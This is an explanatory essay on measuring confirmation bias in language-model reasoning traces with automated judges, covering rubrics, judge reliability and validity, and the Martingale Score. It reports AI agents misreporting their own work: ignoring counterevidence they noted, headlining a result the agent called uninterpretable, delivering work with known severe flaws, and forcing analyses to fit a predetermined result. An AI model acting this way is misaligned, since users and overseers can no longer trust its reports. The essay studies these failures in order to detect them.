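# Detecting confirmation bias in the reasoning of language models with automated judges

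## Confirmation bias, reasoning traces and model judges

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, now often write out long reasoning before they answer. Some of this reasoning shows a similar pattern, in which the model settles on an answer early, meets a result that counts against it, and keeps the answer. Tens of thousands of these passages are too many to read by hand, so researchers have a second language model, the judge, mark where the first model ignored or played down evidence. The judge also makes mistakes, and researchers need to measure its errors before they can rely much on its results.

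Nickerson's (1998) review of the psychological literature, *Confirmation Bias*, used the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor an existing hypothesis. FORRT's glossary entry, *Confirmation bias*, adds selective recall. Nickerson distinguished the bias, described as "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence", from open advocacy, such as a barrister knowingly presenting one side of a case. Work on language models mostly sets aside intent, which is hard to establish for a model, and measures how the model handles the evidence.

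### Search, interpretation and revision

Confirmation bias can affect how a reasoner searches for evidence, interprets it, or revises beliefs in light of it, and the same reasoner may do well at one of these and badly at another. A search is biased when someone runs only the tests that will come out "yes" if the favoured hypothesis is right. Interpretation is biased when someone gives a contrary result less weight than an equally good favourable one. Nickerson notes that people may take in the contrary result and then try to discredit it or explain it away, rather than ignore it.

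Belief revision fails when someone keeps a belief after losing the grounds for it. Nickerson describes a 1975 experiment in which Ross and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them feedback unrelated to their answers. Even after the researchers told them this, those who had received positive feedback rated themselves as better at the task than those who had received negative feedback.

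Whether an observation counts against a hypothesis at all depends on a comparison. Write D for the observation and H for the hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is

P(D | H) / P(D | not H),

the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio near 1 says little either way, and a ratio below 1 makes the observation disconfirming evidence. To update, one multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by the ratio. A common slip, on Nickerson's account, is to look only at the top half of the fraction: people ask whether the result fits their hypothesis and never ask how well it would fit the alternatives.

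### Wason's rule-discovery task

The best-known experiment on confirmation bias, Wason's (1960) *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, examined how people search for evidence. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it by writing down further sets of three. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, which is broader than nearly all the rules people would guess from 2, 4, 6. One student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. Told that all four fitted, she announced that each number is two more than the last. Every set she tried fitted both her rule and the true one, so no number of such sets could have shown which rule was correct. A single set such as 1, 2, 3 could have, because it fits the true rule but not hers.

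Six of the 29 students gave the right rule at their first announcement. Wason had also made the students write a reason beside each set, which in effect gave him a reasoning trace to score by hand. For each student, he counted the sets that conflicted with the written reasons and the sets that agreed with them. The ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22 whose first announcement was wrong.

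Wetherick objected in 1962 that you can't tell from a set of numbers what the student was trying to do with it. A student who writes 3, 5, 7 may be trying to confirm "numbers increasing by two" or to eliminate "even numbers ascending". Wason replied with further data. Nickerson reports that some of the participants understood falsification and many did not.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the game to eleven language models from 2024 and 2025, counting each Qwen3 model twice, with its reasoning mode on and off. Each model had to state its current guess before every test, which partly meets Wetherick's objection, and a program then checked whether the test agreed with the guess. Without any special instructions, the ratio of conflicting to agreeing tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model favoured tests that fitted its guess. (Such a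 test is not always a mistake, since it can still refute a guess that is too broad.) More written reasoning did not remove this tendency. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games instead of 33%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

### Traces, judges and rubrics

A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes between the question and the answer, such as candidate answers, calculations and revisions. An agent is a model that runs in a loop and can call tools such as a search engine or a simulator, and its trace also contains the tool calls and their results. In a common format called ReAct, each round consists of a thought, an action and an observation. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran such agents in eight scientific domains. In one, the agent had to identify unknown metal ions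 at a simulated chemistry bench by adding reagents, measuring pH and performing flame tests.

A trace may not show every change of mind. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), a planning-style agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on stating an updated belief. A reader of such a trace sees experiments and then a conclusion, and has to guess which result, if any, changed the agent's view.

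The judge receives the trace and a rubric, the written criteria and score levels it must apply, and returns a label, a score, a quoted passage or a combination of these. Ríos-García and colleagues published their prompts in full. Their judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, also one of the three models they studied. It read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and attached labels from a fixed list: hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment, commitment, final answer, and a neutral label for housekeeping. For each label, it had to quote a supporting passage verbatim and give the message number. In a second pass, it linked the labelled steps, for instance by marking that a piece of evidence informs a judgment or contradicts a hypothesis.

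A program searches the finished diagram for set patterns, and the prompts never ask the judge whether the agent was biased. A hypothesis with no link to a test is an "untested claim", and a result that the agent collects but never uses is "evidence non-uptake". A program can also check the quotations by looking for each passage in the message it supposedly came from. Inexact quotations accounted for over 80% of the 25,369 warnings from the automatic checks, and the researchers flagged those annotations but kept them.

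Other rubrics have the judge give the verdict directly. For example, the judge could return 0 if the model gave contrary evidence the weight it deserved, 1 if it mentioned the evidence but explained it away without a test, and 2 if it never mentioned the evidence. This is quicker, but it leaves the judge to decide how much weight the evidence deserved, which is the hard part.

### The silver test

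Suppose an agent has to work out which metal ion a solution contains, and its first hypothesis is silver. It adds chloride, which should produce a white precipitate if silver is present, because silver chloride hardly dissolves in water. The tool reports no precipitate. The agent writes that the sample was probably too dilute, and answers "silver". This example is invented, but silver is one of the ions on the simulated bench of Ríos-García and colleagues.

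One reader marks the trace as biased because the missing precipitate was evidence against silver, and the agent dismissed it with an untested explanation, though it could have tried concentrating the sample or adding a different reagent. Another reader lets the trace pass because the agent reported the result openly, named a real way this test can fail, and made a choice.

Both have read the trace correctly, but they differ over how probable a clear solution would be if silver were present. Some made-up figures show how, depending on that probability, "silver" can be the best answer or a poor one in the same trace. Suppose the agent starts out 80% confident in silver, and a clear solution has a probability of 0.95 when there is no silver (lead, for one, can also precipitate with chloride). If samples on this bench are usually strong, silver might leave the solution clear one time in ten.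 The agent's confidence should then drop to about 30%, and "silver" is a poor answer. If weak samples are common and silver leaves the solution clear six times in ten, confidence should drop only to about 72%, and "silver" is still the best answer.

Neither reader would claim that the agent ignored the result. *Ignored evidence* is disconfirming evidence that was available to the model but played no part in its later reasoning. *Discounted evidence* is disconfirming evidence that appears in the trace but gets less weight than a stated standard requires. The complaint here is about discounting, and it is not definite until the reader states the standard. Evidence non-uptake is a different category because it includes unused results that favour the hypothesis as well as those that oppose it. Ríos-García and colleagues found non-uptake in 68% of traces, but because of this difference, that figure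 is not a rate of confirmation bias. The silver trace would not count as non-uptake, because the agent does respond to the missing precipitate.

A real trace from the same study resembles the silver case. An agent was identifying a molecule from its spectra and had proposed an isopropyl ester. It simulated the candidate's spectrum and found a signal for six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal for three. The agent wrote that the compound was therefore not an isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester. Ríos-García and colleagues call this pattern "contradiction without repair".

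Their judge could easily miss the contradiction in the silver trace, though, because its prompt forbids outside knowledge and the silver agent never wrote that chloride should have produced a solid. A judge that strictly followed the prompt would have no sentence to quote as evidence of the contradiction.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent scorings of the same item agree. Researchers can measure it by giving the silver trace to the same judge ten times, to two different judges, or to a judge and a chemist, and comparing the labels. Repeated scoring is useful because models choose their words partly at random. Ríos-García and colleagues ran their judge at a temperature of 0.7, at which the same prompt can yield different labels. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. *BiasTrace* (2026),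 a scheme in which a judge labels behaviours in reasoning traces, omits two labels because the judge and the human annotators agreed on them too rarely.

Validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. If judges use a rubric that marks a trace as biased when the model fails to mention a contrary result, they will all pass the silver trace on every repetition. They will agree perfectly, but they will all be wrong if the sample was in fact strong and the agent had no reason to think otherwise. Similarly, a judge that treats the word "probably" as a sign of excuse-making will flag the silver trace every time. It will just as consistently flag a careful trace in which the agent wrote "probably too dilute", concentrated the sample and ran the test again. In both cases the scores agree because the judges apply the same rule each time, so the agreement doesn't show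 whether the rule is correct.

Something outside the rubric can also cause a consistent scoring error. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges checked the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge had also read a false remark from a supposed expert who had screened the run. That judge failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. If such a remark biases a judge in the same direction every time, repeating the scoring will not reveal the error.

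Reliability still matters, since a judge that calls the reasoning trace about silver biased on one run and unbiased on the next must be wrong once. But checking validity requires evidence beyond another opinion. A simulated bench can provide it, because whoever prepares the sample knows whether it contains silver and how much, and can create both cases where the excuse about dilution is sound and cases where it isn't.

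*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) applies this kind of check to an easier task, grading answers as correct, incorrect or no choice. Its evidence on validity comes from 330 cases whose grades were true by construction. All seven judges scored at least 0.967 on these cases and six were perfect, compared with 0.633 for a fixed-rule program that could not abstain. In a separate audit, which bears only on reliability, a judge from a different model family agreed with 95.6% of an earlier set of grades. Neither result shows whether the same judges could separate discounting from reasonable caution, where the right label depends on how much weight the evidence deserved.

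Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 test cases for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They chose not to have a model judge check the cases, citing the inconsistencies and biases of such judges, and instead read a sample of 300 by hand.

### Where to look for the bias

Researchers also disagree about where to look for the bias. Some treat the reasoning trace as the evidence and think a judge with a good rubric should score it step by step, as Ríos-García and colleagues did. Others think only a comparison of many runs can reveal the bias. *Martingale Score* (2025), for example, measures how entrenched a model's beliefs are by how well the belief it expresses before extended reasoning predicts the way that belief later changes. A third group argues that the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer, so a test for bias has to examine more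 than the text.

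## The case for scoring the written trace

A model's final answer doesn't show how the model handled the evidence. Suppose two agents answer "silver" even though an expected precipitate never formed. One weighed that result and found a good reason to set it aside, while the other lost track of it ten steps earlier. A grader who sees only the answers will give both agents full marks if the sample contains silver and fail both if it doesn't. Either way, the grader can't tell which one reasoned badly.

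Real runs have the same problem. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks based on published papers to eight combinations of model and agent software, and examined all 800 runs in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 found the source paper behind its task and described the paper's method as a replicable design, but then measured something else. It got the maximum score of 1.0 because its conclusion happened to be in the right direction. Only the log shows that the agent had found the right method and dropped it.

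Another agent tested whether a simple model could beat a neural network at forecasting heating and cooling loads, and reported that the simple model did 22.4% better. But the network had learned almost nothing. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that over 60% was typical. The agent called its main finding "uninterpretable" in its review section, yet still opened the abstract with the 22.4%. A judge that reads the whole record can quote both the sentence in which the agent recognised the problem and the abstract that omits it. Anyone who disagrees can check both passages.

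An agent's trace also includes tool results, which come from outside the model, so a reader knows which evidence the agent had and when it arrived. Later steps also build on earlier ones. Ríos-García and colleagues took failed runs, replayed all but the last step or two to a fresh agent, and let it finish the task. When the task was to identify molecules or ions, the new agent succeeded at most 12% of the time. A wrong hypothesis in the replayed steps may have misled it, or it may have had too few steps and too little of the sample left. Scoring the trace assumes that the written reasoning was connected to the answer, which some researchers dispute.

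### Following one result through a trace

When a result counts against the model's current hypothesis, a judge can follow it through the trace and look for seven things in order.

| What the judge looks for | Example from a careful silver trace | Failure if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The contrary result was available | The agent added chloride, and the tool reported no precipitate | One-sided search: the agent ran only tests likely to agree with it |
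| The trace mentions the result | "No precipitate formed" | Omission |
| The trace gives its correct implication | "Silver should have produced a solid" | Misreading |
| The agent gives a reason for any discounting | "The sample may be too dilute" | Unexplained dismissal |
| The hypothesis or the confidence in it changes | "Silver is now less likely" | Dismissal or rescue, depending on whether the agent gave a reason |
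| A further test checks the reason | The agent concentrates the sample and adds chloride again | After-the-fact rescue: an untested excuse saves the hypothesis |
| The answer reports the result | "Silver, although the first chloride test was negative" | Omission from the answer |

A sound trace doesn't need all of these steps. An agent that drops the silver hypothesis as soon as the solution stays clear has nothing to explain away, and one that keeps the hypothesis but lowers its confidence may have done enough. An agent that stays just as confident needs to give a reason and test it, because an excuse invented after the result can save almost any hypothesis. Checking that a trace contains these steps doesn't show whether a particular excuse was good enough, because that depends on the chemistry.

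Some of these failures are much easier to find than others. A program can catch plain omissions by listing every tool result and checking whether later text refers to it. Spotting a misreading requires knowledge of the subject. One-sided search is harder still to detect, because there is no passage to quote and the judge must identify the test that the agent never ran.

Even omission can be hard to recognise, since an agent can mention a result without using it. In one trace published by Ríos-García and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule with the formula C18H14O2. It retrieved a list of 20 candidate structures that included the right one. It wrote that it could see several candidates, and later that it would focus on those with a methyl ester group. Then it simulated the spectrum of methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which has only 16 carbon atoms and so can't have been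 on the list. A judge that looked for mentions of the list would pass this trace. The published annotation marks the list as unused, and readers can confirm this by counting the carbon atoms.

Words such as "however" and "wait" are weak evidence of revision for the same reason. They count as evidence only if they are more common in traces where the model revises its view than in traces where it doesn't. Many agents express doubt and then carry on. The agent with the isopropyl ester rejected its own answer in writing and then submitted it. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent identified a severe flaw in its own work and delivered the work without fixing it. A judge therefore has to check what the model did after writing "wait". A model can also change its mind without using any such word, for example by silently correcting a file path in its next tool call.

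### From trace to diagram

Ríos-García and colleagues based their scoring on this kind of tracking. They collected over 25,000 runs from three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B), each in two kinds of agent software. The judge annotated 626 traces, all in the ReAct format and chosen to cover the different domains, models and difficulty levels. The percentages they report for reasoning failures therefore come from about one run in forty.

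The judge follows fixed labelling rules. Every tool result counts as evidence, whatever it contains, and every tool call counts as either a test or neutral housekeeping. A claim that the agent could later revise, such as "this suggests silver", is a hypothesis. Any comment on a result that goes beyond repeating it is a judgment. Commitment takes the most interpretation, because the judge must infer from the agent's actions that it has settled on an answer the evidence doesn't fully support and refuses to revise it. Two experts tried the prompts on 50 traces and rewrote the prompts until both found the annotations reliable.

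In the second pass, the judge can draw six kinds of link. A hypothesis or judgment can lead to a test, and a test yields evidence. Evidence can inform a judgment, a hypothesis or a commitment, or it can contradict a hypothesis. Two hypotheses can compete, and a revised hypothesis can replace an earlier one. The paper's main text lists belief updates among the labelled steps, but the published prompts represent an update only as the link between an old hypothesis and its replacement. If an agent's confidence in silver drops from 80% to 72%, which was the right change in the example where weak samples are common, the diagram has no place to record that update.

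Two of the patterns that the program looks for in the finished diagrams are closer to confirmation bias than evidence non-uptake is. In "one-sided confirmation", the agent commits to an answer and the diagram contains no contradicting evidence. In "contradiction without repair", the agent neither revises a contradicted hypothesis nor proposes an alternative, as in the isopropyl ester trace. The researchers also looked for good practice, such as "refutation-driven belief revision", in which evidence leads the agent to a new hypothesis.

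Only 26% of the annotated traces contained a refutation-driven revision, against the 68% with evidence non-uptake, and in 71% the agent never updated a hypothesis at all. The three models differed a lot:

| Share of traces containing the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence non-uptake | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Contradiction without repair | 23% | 24% | 8% |
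| One-sided confirmation | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Refutation-driven belief revision | 41% | 21% | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of non-uptake of the three models, and GPT-OSS-120B had by far the lowest. But Claude also had the lowest rate of one-sided confirmation, and it revised a hypothesis after a refutation in about three times as many traces as GPT-OSS-120B. The two patterns closest to confirmation bias appeared in 6% to 24% of traces, depending on the model and the pattern, far below the 68% in the paper's abstract.

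A passage in the paper's appendix gives figures that conflict with the table above. It puts non-uptake at 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o, and refutation-driven revision at 4% and 1%. The table's figures are probably the right ones, because they fit the overall rates of 68% and 26% much better.

### What counts as unused evidence

Some of the evidence behind the 68% may have had no bearing on any hypothesis. Under the labelling rules, a message confirming that a file was saved counts as evidence, so an agent that reads it and moves on can be recorded as having ignored evidence. Non-uptake ranged from 60% in domains where the agent has to form and test hypotheses to 82% in domains where it mostly carries out a known procedure. If the pattern came mainly from agents protecting a favoured hypothesis, one would expect non-uptake to be more common in the hypothesis-testing domains.

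The judge's labelling can also inflate the figure. The prompt instructs the judge to omit a link when it is uncertain, which keeps it from inventing reasoning that isn't in the text. But evidence counts as unused when its link is missing, so if the judge omits a real link, a result that the agent used may be counted as ignored.

The list of permitted links causes a similar problem because it allows no link directly from evidence to the next test or to the final answer. An agent that sees a clear solution and immediately tries another reagent has probably used the result, but the diagram will show the result as unused unless the agent also interprets it in writing. The automatic checks found 2,822 forbidden links, which the program deletes. The judge also reads the trace in windows, and two messages only six apart can fall into different windows, so it may never see a result and its use together.

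Missed links make the agents look worse in two ways. The judge counts too many failures that are defined by an absent link, such as untested claims, unused evidence and beliefs that never change. It also counts too few cases of good practice, since it must draw the links in a refutation-driven revision for that revision to be counted. Some of the gap that Ríos-García and colleagues report between failures and good practice could therefore come from the judge's caution. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with nearly all of the judge's annotations, but they seem to have rated only the labels and links that were there, so their review probably would not have caught omitted links.

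One of the paper's examples suggests that this happens. GPT-4o was setting up a molecular simulation and gave the program a directory, /potentials/SW, as if it were a file. The researchers present the trace as a typical "fixed belief" and comment that the agent never revised the belief. But about ten messages later, the script pointed to /potentials/SW/Si.sw, a file inside that directory. The agent had corrected its mistake in a tool call, but the diagram contains no update.

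Longer traces also give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose an agent leaves each piece of evidence unused with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that a trace with n pieces of evidence contains at least one unused piece is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 41% for 5 pieces and 69% for 11. For 4 pieces it is 34%, and for 16 it is 81%, which almost reproduces the gap between GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any difference in how carefully the two models treat each result. Claude did tend to make more tool calls than the other models. Longer traces also offer more opportunities for good practice, which may partly explain why Claude has the most revisions. A rate per piece of evidence, or per contradiction, would remove much of this effect.

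The narrower patterns also have weaknesses. One-sided confirmation only requires that the diagram contain no contradicting evidence, so an agent whose first guess was right and whose tests all agreed with it can match the pattern if the judge thinks it settled too early. The researchers are also inconsistent about a pattern in which the agent keeps its hypothesis and adjusts the test. Their table lists it as good practice, but their text lists it as a failure called "ad-hoc rescue". Both descriptions can be correct, because the pattern covers concentrating the sample and adding chloride again as well as changing the test repeatedly until it gives the desired result.

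Contradiction without repair is the best of these measures for detecting confirmation bias, because the judge must quote both the hypothesis and the contradiction from the text. The measure misses agents that don't mention a contrary result, so the true rate of mishandled evidence could be higher than 8% to 24%. It could also be lower, if some of the agents were right to keep their hypotheses. And because the judge was also one of the agents, it may well miss contradictions in its own traces that it failed to notice as an agent.

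### Telling omission from dismissal

An agent may leave contrary evidence out of its conclusion because it lost track of the evidence or because it was working towards a particular answer. Fei and colleagues use 45 failure labels that come close to making this distinction. Three of the labels describe related failures. In 33.9% of runs, the agent found relevant knowledge but never applied it. In 60.8%, it acknowledged counterevidence in its analysis but ignored it in its conclusions. In 39.2%, it forced its experiment or analysis to fit a predetermined result. A separate "confirmation bias" label covers agents that focus only on favourable data and ignore failed checks and counterevidence.

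Experts first read complete runs, wrote down the failures they saw, and grouped them into patterns. Three experts then labelled the same 50 runs and revised the definitions over five rounds. After that, a judge agent analysed all 800 runs. It could open the logs, code, data and reports, and run code. It had to cover each stage of the research and support every problem it reported with checkable evidence, such as a line number in a log or an exact value. A program sent back analyses that were not detailed enough, and a final pass turned the accepted ones into labels.

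Access to the files can help a judge find omissions, because a result that an agent leaves out of its report may appear only in a log or data file. On the 50 runs that the experts labelled, the judge agent found 80.7% of the failures they marked. A simpler judge, which read only the transcript in a single call, found 63.5%. The two judges also followed different procedures, so the files may account for only part of the difference.

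These labels describe what an agent did with the evidence better than they describe why. The researchers group acknowledged-but-ignored evidence under scientific integrity, with metric hacking and conclusions fixed in advance, and unapplied knowledge under poor grounding. But their main example of acknowledged-but-ignored evidence is the forecasting run with the broken neural network, and they write that the agent did nothing dishonest there. Another of their labels doesn't separate intent from carelessness at all, since it covers agents that omit important limitations "deliberately or carelessly".

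The 60.8% is therefore best read as the share of runs in which counterevidence appeared in the analysis but not in the conclusion. To show that the agent favoured one answer, a judge would need to find that it treated favourable and unfavourable results of the same quality differently, and a single trace seldom contains such a pair. The effect of length also applies here, since the runs averaged 92 steps and received about 16 failure labels each. Still, this failure is much closer to discounting evidence than non-uptake is, and the figure comes from newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

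### Reasoning scores and correct answers

If trace scores measure how well a model handles evidence, models with higher scores should usually get more answers right. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, compared the two on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, and in each round the model could request clinical information, one item at a time, before it gave a diagnosis and recommended treatment. Because of the study's scale, the researchers used a model as the judge and checked its accuracy against one haematologist with ten years of clinical experience.

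They scored the reasoning with an adapted version of R-IDEA, a rubric for clinical reasoning. A trace can get up to four points for its summary of the case, and up to two each for the differential diagnosis, the explanation and the alternatives it considers. The 1,008 scored traces came from the 17 models that provided their full reasoning. The traces averaged 8.22 out of 10, and 91% scored at least 6, a threshold that earlier work proposed for high-quality reasoning.

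The abstract describes these scores as "decorrelated from accuracy", but the results section reports a positive correlation of 0.56 (p = 0.02). That p-value fits a comparison of 17 model averages, not 1,008 separate traces. The result suggests that models with better reasoning scores tend to be more accurate, but it doesn't show that a given model's higher-scoring traces are more likely to end in the right diagnosis. A simple count of how much of the available information a model requested did at least as well, with the share requested having a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy across all 32 models in the study.

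None of the four parts of R-IDEA directly scores whether the model gave contrary evidence its proper weight, or whether it requested the test that could have proved it wrong. Models obtained 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, while most models' reasoning scores rose slightly over the same rounds. A model can explain a diagnosis well and mention alternatives in its trace without ever requesting the available result that would have ruled the diagnosis out.

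Braitsch and colleagues also labelled the traces for cognitive biases and process errors, such as anchoring (sticking to a first impression) and stopping the search too early. They found errors in only 8.8% of traces. But of the 323 diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right in the first round, 212 were still not fully right in the last. Anchoring doesn't explain all of these, since the last round requires a more exact diagnosis than the first. Even so, the gap between the two results is large enough that much of the anchoring may not have shown up in the traces.

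### Making the agent record its beliefs

A judge has to guess at many of an agent's beliefs because the agent never wrote them down. To address this, *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, under which the agent logs each hypothesis and the probability that it is true. To change the probability, the agent has to attach a piece of evidence, mark it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and explain the new value. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. It can't delete or overwrite earlier entries.

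With such a log, a reader can work out how much weight the agent gave to a result. In one run, a single piece of evidence lowered the probability of a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16. Dividing the odds after the result by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio that the agent had in effect used:

(0.16 / 0.84) ÷ (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 0.35.

The agent treated the result as about a third as likely if the hypothesis was true as if it was false. A materials scientist may think this ratio should have been 0.1 or 0.8, which is a much more definite disagreement than one over whether the agent "discounted" the evidence.

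The agent still chooses the probabilities. It also certifies whether its own computational results are trustworthy, and uncertified results go into the log but don't change the probability. A biased agent could certify results that support its hypothesis and reject those that refute it. Anyone with the log could check for this by comparing how often the agent rejected each kind.

The evidence that the protocol improves reasoning is thin. The comparison with the planning-style agent, which recorded no belief updates, had only three runs per condition, and the two agents had unequal chances of showing an update. Under the protocol, a fixed rule counts any tool call that changes a probability as an update. The planning-style agent had no such tool, so GPT-5.5, which was also the model behind both agents, had to recognise any update in that agent's free text. Weaker models also did not always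 keep up the log. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any hypothesis.

In three research tasks, the evidence moved the probabilities of many hypotheses across 0.5, in either direction. But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. The researchers offer two explanations. The agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested its favourites severely enough. The first explanation has some support, since hypotheses that the agent formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, and it could only merge hypotheses that already had evidence attached. But the second remains possible, because the log contains only the tests that the agent chose to run.

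## The case for comparing runs instead of reading one

Suppose a model starts out 60% confident that a bill will pass, reasons for a page and ends at 75%. A judge that reads the page can't easily tell whether the model weighed the arguments fairly or collected support for what it already thought, because a fair reasoner also sometimes ends up more confident than it began. But if the model reasons through 200 questions and its confidence nearly always moves towards the side it favoured at the start, it probably isn't weighing the arguments fairly.

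An experimenter can also change only the evidence. If an agent answers "silver" whether or not chloride produces a precipitate, the test result had no effect on the answer, however carefully the trace discusses it.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, give a short proof that no score based on a single run can establish that the answer depended on the evidence. For any trace and answer, two agents could both write exactly that text on the same data, although one would change its answer if the data changed and the other wouldn't. A judge that sees only this run has to score both agents the same. A trace can still make one explanation much more likely than the other, but not certain. The proof also applies to comparisons, since two agents that behave alike on two versions of the data may differ on a third. But a comparison shows what the agent does when the evidence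 changes, which a judge of a single trace has to guess.

### Why a fair reasoner's updates are unpredictable

A fair reasoner can't expect to become more confident. If it did expect that, it should already be more confident now. In the silver example with strong samples, a clear solution lowers the agent's confidence from 80% to about 30%. But the probability of a clear solution is only 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.27. The other 73% of the time a precipitate forms, which raises the agent's confidence to about 99%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

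0.27 × 0.296 + 0.73 × 0.986 ≈ 0.80,

which is where the agent started. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. Write b for the belief before an update and Δb for the change. For a Bayesian, a reasoner who updates exactly as probability theory requires, the expected value of Δb is zero whatever b is.

*Martingale Score* turns this into a test. It fits a straight line to many updates,

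Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error,

and the score is the estimated slope β₁. In a large sample the slope equals Cov(Δb, b) / Var(b), the covariance of the change with the starting belief divided by the variance of the starting belief. A Bayesian's changes average zero at every starting belief, so the covariance is zero and so is the slope. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that beliefs drift back towards the middle.

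Here is a made-up example with two models and four questions:

| Belief before reasoning | Model A, after | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 30% |
| 40% | 38% | 20% |
| 60% | 62% | 70% |
| 80% | 86% | 80% |

Model A's changes are −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06. To get the slope, we multiply each change by the distance of the starting belief from the average of 0.5, add the products (0.04), and divide by the sum of the squared distances (0.20), which gives Model A a score of 0.2. Model B changes its mind by larger amounts but scores zero, because its starting belief doesn't predict which way it will move. The score therefore doesn't penalise a model for changing its mind a lot or a little. No single row of the table shows that Model A is entrenched, since a move like the one from 80% to 86% could be exactly right.

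### Scores in forecasting, debate and peer review

The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on three kinds of question. The first came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket and concerned events still open at the models' training cut-off. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. For the third, the model acted as an area chair at a machine learning conference and decided whether to accept a paper based on its abstract and reviews. Models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. The researchers gave them no system prompt, one instructing them to be critical of their prior opinion, or one instructing them to argue only for what they already believed.

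With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. Averaging the published scores over the six models gives:

| Question type | No system prompt | "Be critical" | "Argue only for your belief" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

These scores measure entrenchment per reasoning step. At a score of 0.1, a belief that starts 20 points higher than another can be expected to gain 2 points on it at each step, and the effect can build up over a long trace. Scores varied less between models than between question types. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, was significantly less entrenched than the other five, which were similar. Debate reduced entrenchment overall, and none of its forecasting scores differed significantly from zero. In paper review,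 however, debate often produced higher entrenchment scores than step-by-step reasoning.

The prompts served as a check on the measure. A model told to defend its belief should look more entrenched, so that prompt should have raised the score most. It did raise scores in forecasting, but it lowered them in paper review, one of the three domains. Three of the six models had negative scores there under that prompt, and these were the only negative scores among the 54. The paper reports an average of 0.086 for step-by-step paper review over all prompts, but the separate scores give that figure only if one ignores the minus signs. With them, the average is 0.057.

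The researchers also compared the scores with accuracy, which they measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In forecasting, combinations of model, prompt and method with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. On the fitted line for step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to forecasts slightly better than always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 to forecasts worse than that. This supports the measure, but it doesn't show that entrenchment caused the errors, although the researchers claim in places that it did. A model that overstates its confidence would tend to do badly on both scores. The researchers could not show the same link in paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

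### The judge inside the Martingale Score

The Martingale Score doesn't need a judge to decide whether evidence deserved more weight, but it still needs one to supply the beliefs. The researchers distrusted the models' own confidence figures, so they gave GPT-4o the question and the list of reasoning steps and had it fill in a probability for each step. (Beliefs can also be read from a model's answer probabilities or internal activations.)

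GPT-4o is prompted to give its *own* belief as an "independent third-party observer", starting before it has read any reasoning and again after each step. The score therefore measures how the text changes a reader's belief. That may explain the odd result in paper review. If a model's reasoning strongly favours rejecting almost every paper, it will pull the judge's varied starting beliefs towards the same low number. The highest beliefs then fall furthest, so the slope is negative even though the model's position never changed.

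GPT-4o's belief ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other judge models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each rated about 20 problems. These correlations measure agreement on the level of belief, but the Martingale Score depends on changes in belief between steps, which are usually much smaller. Two judges could agree on which questions deserve high probabilities and still disagree about which steps raised the probability.

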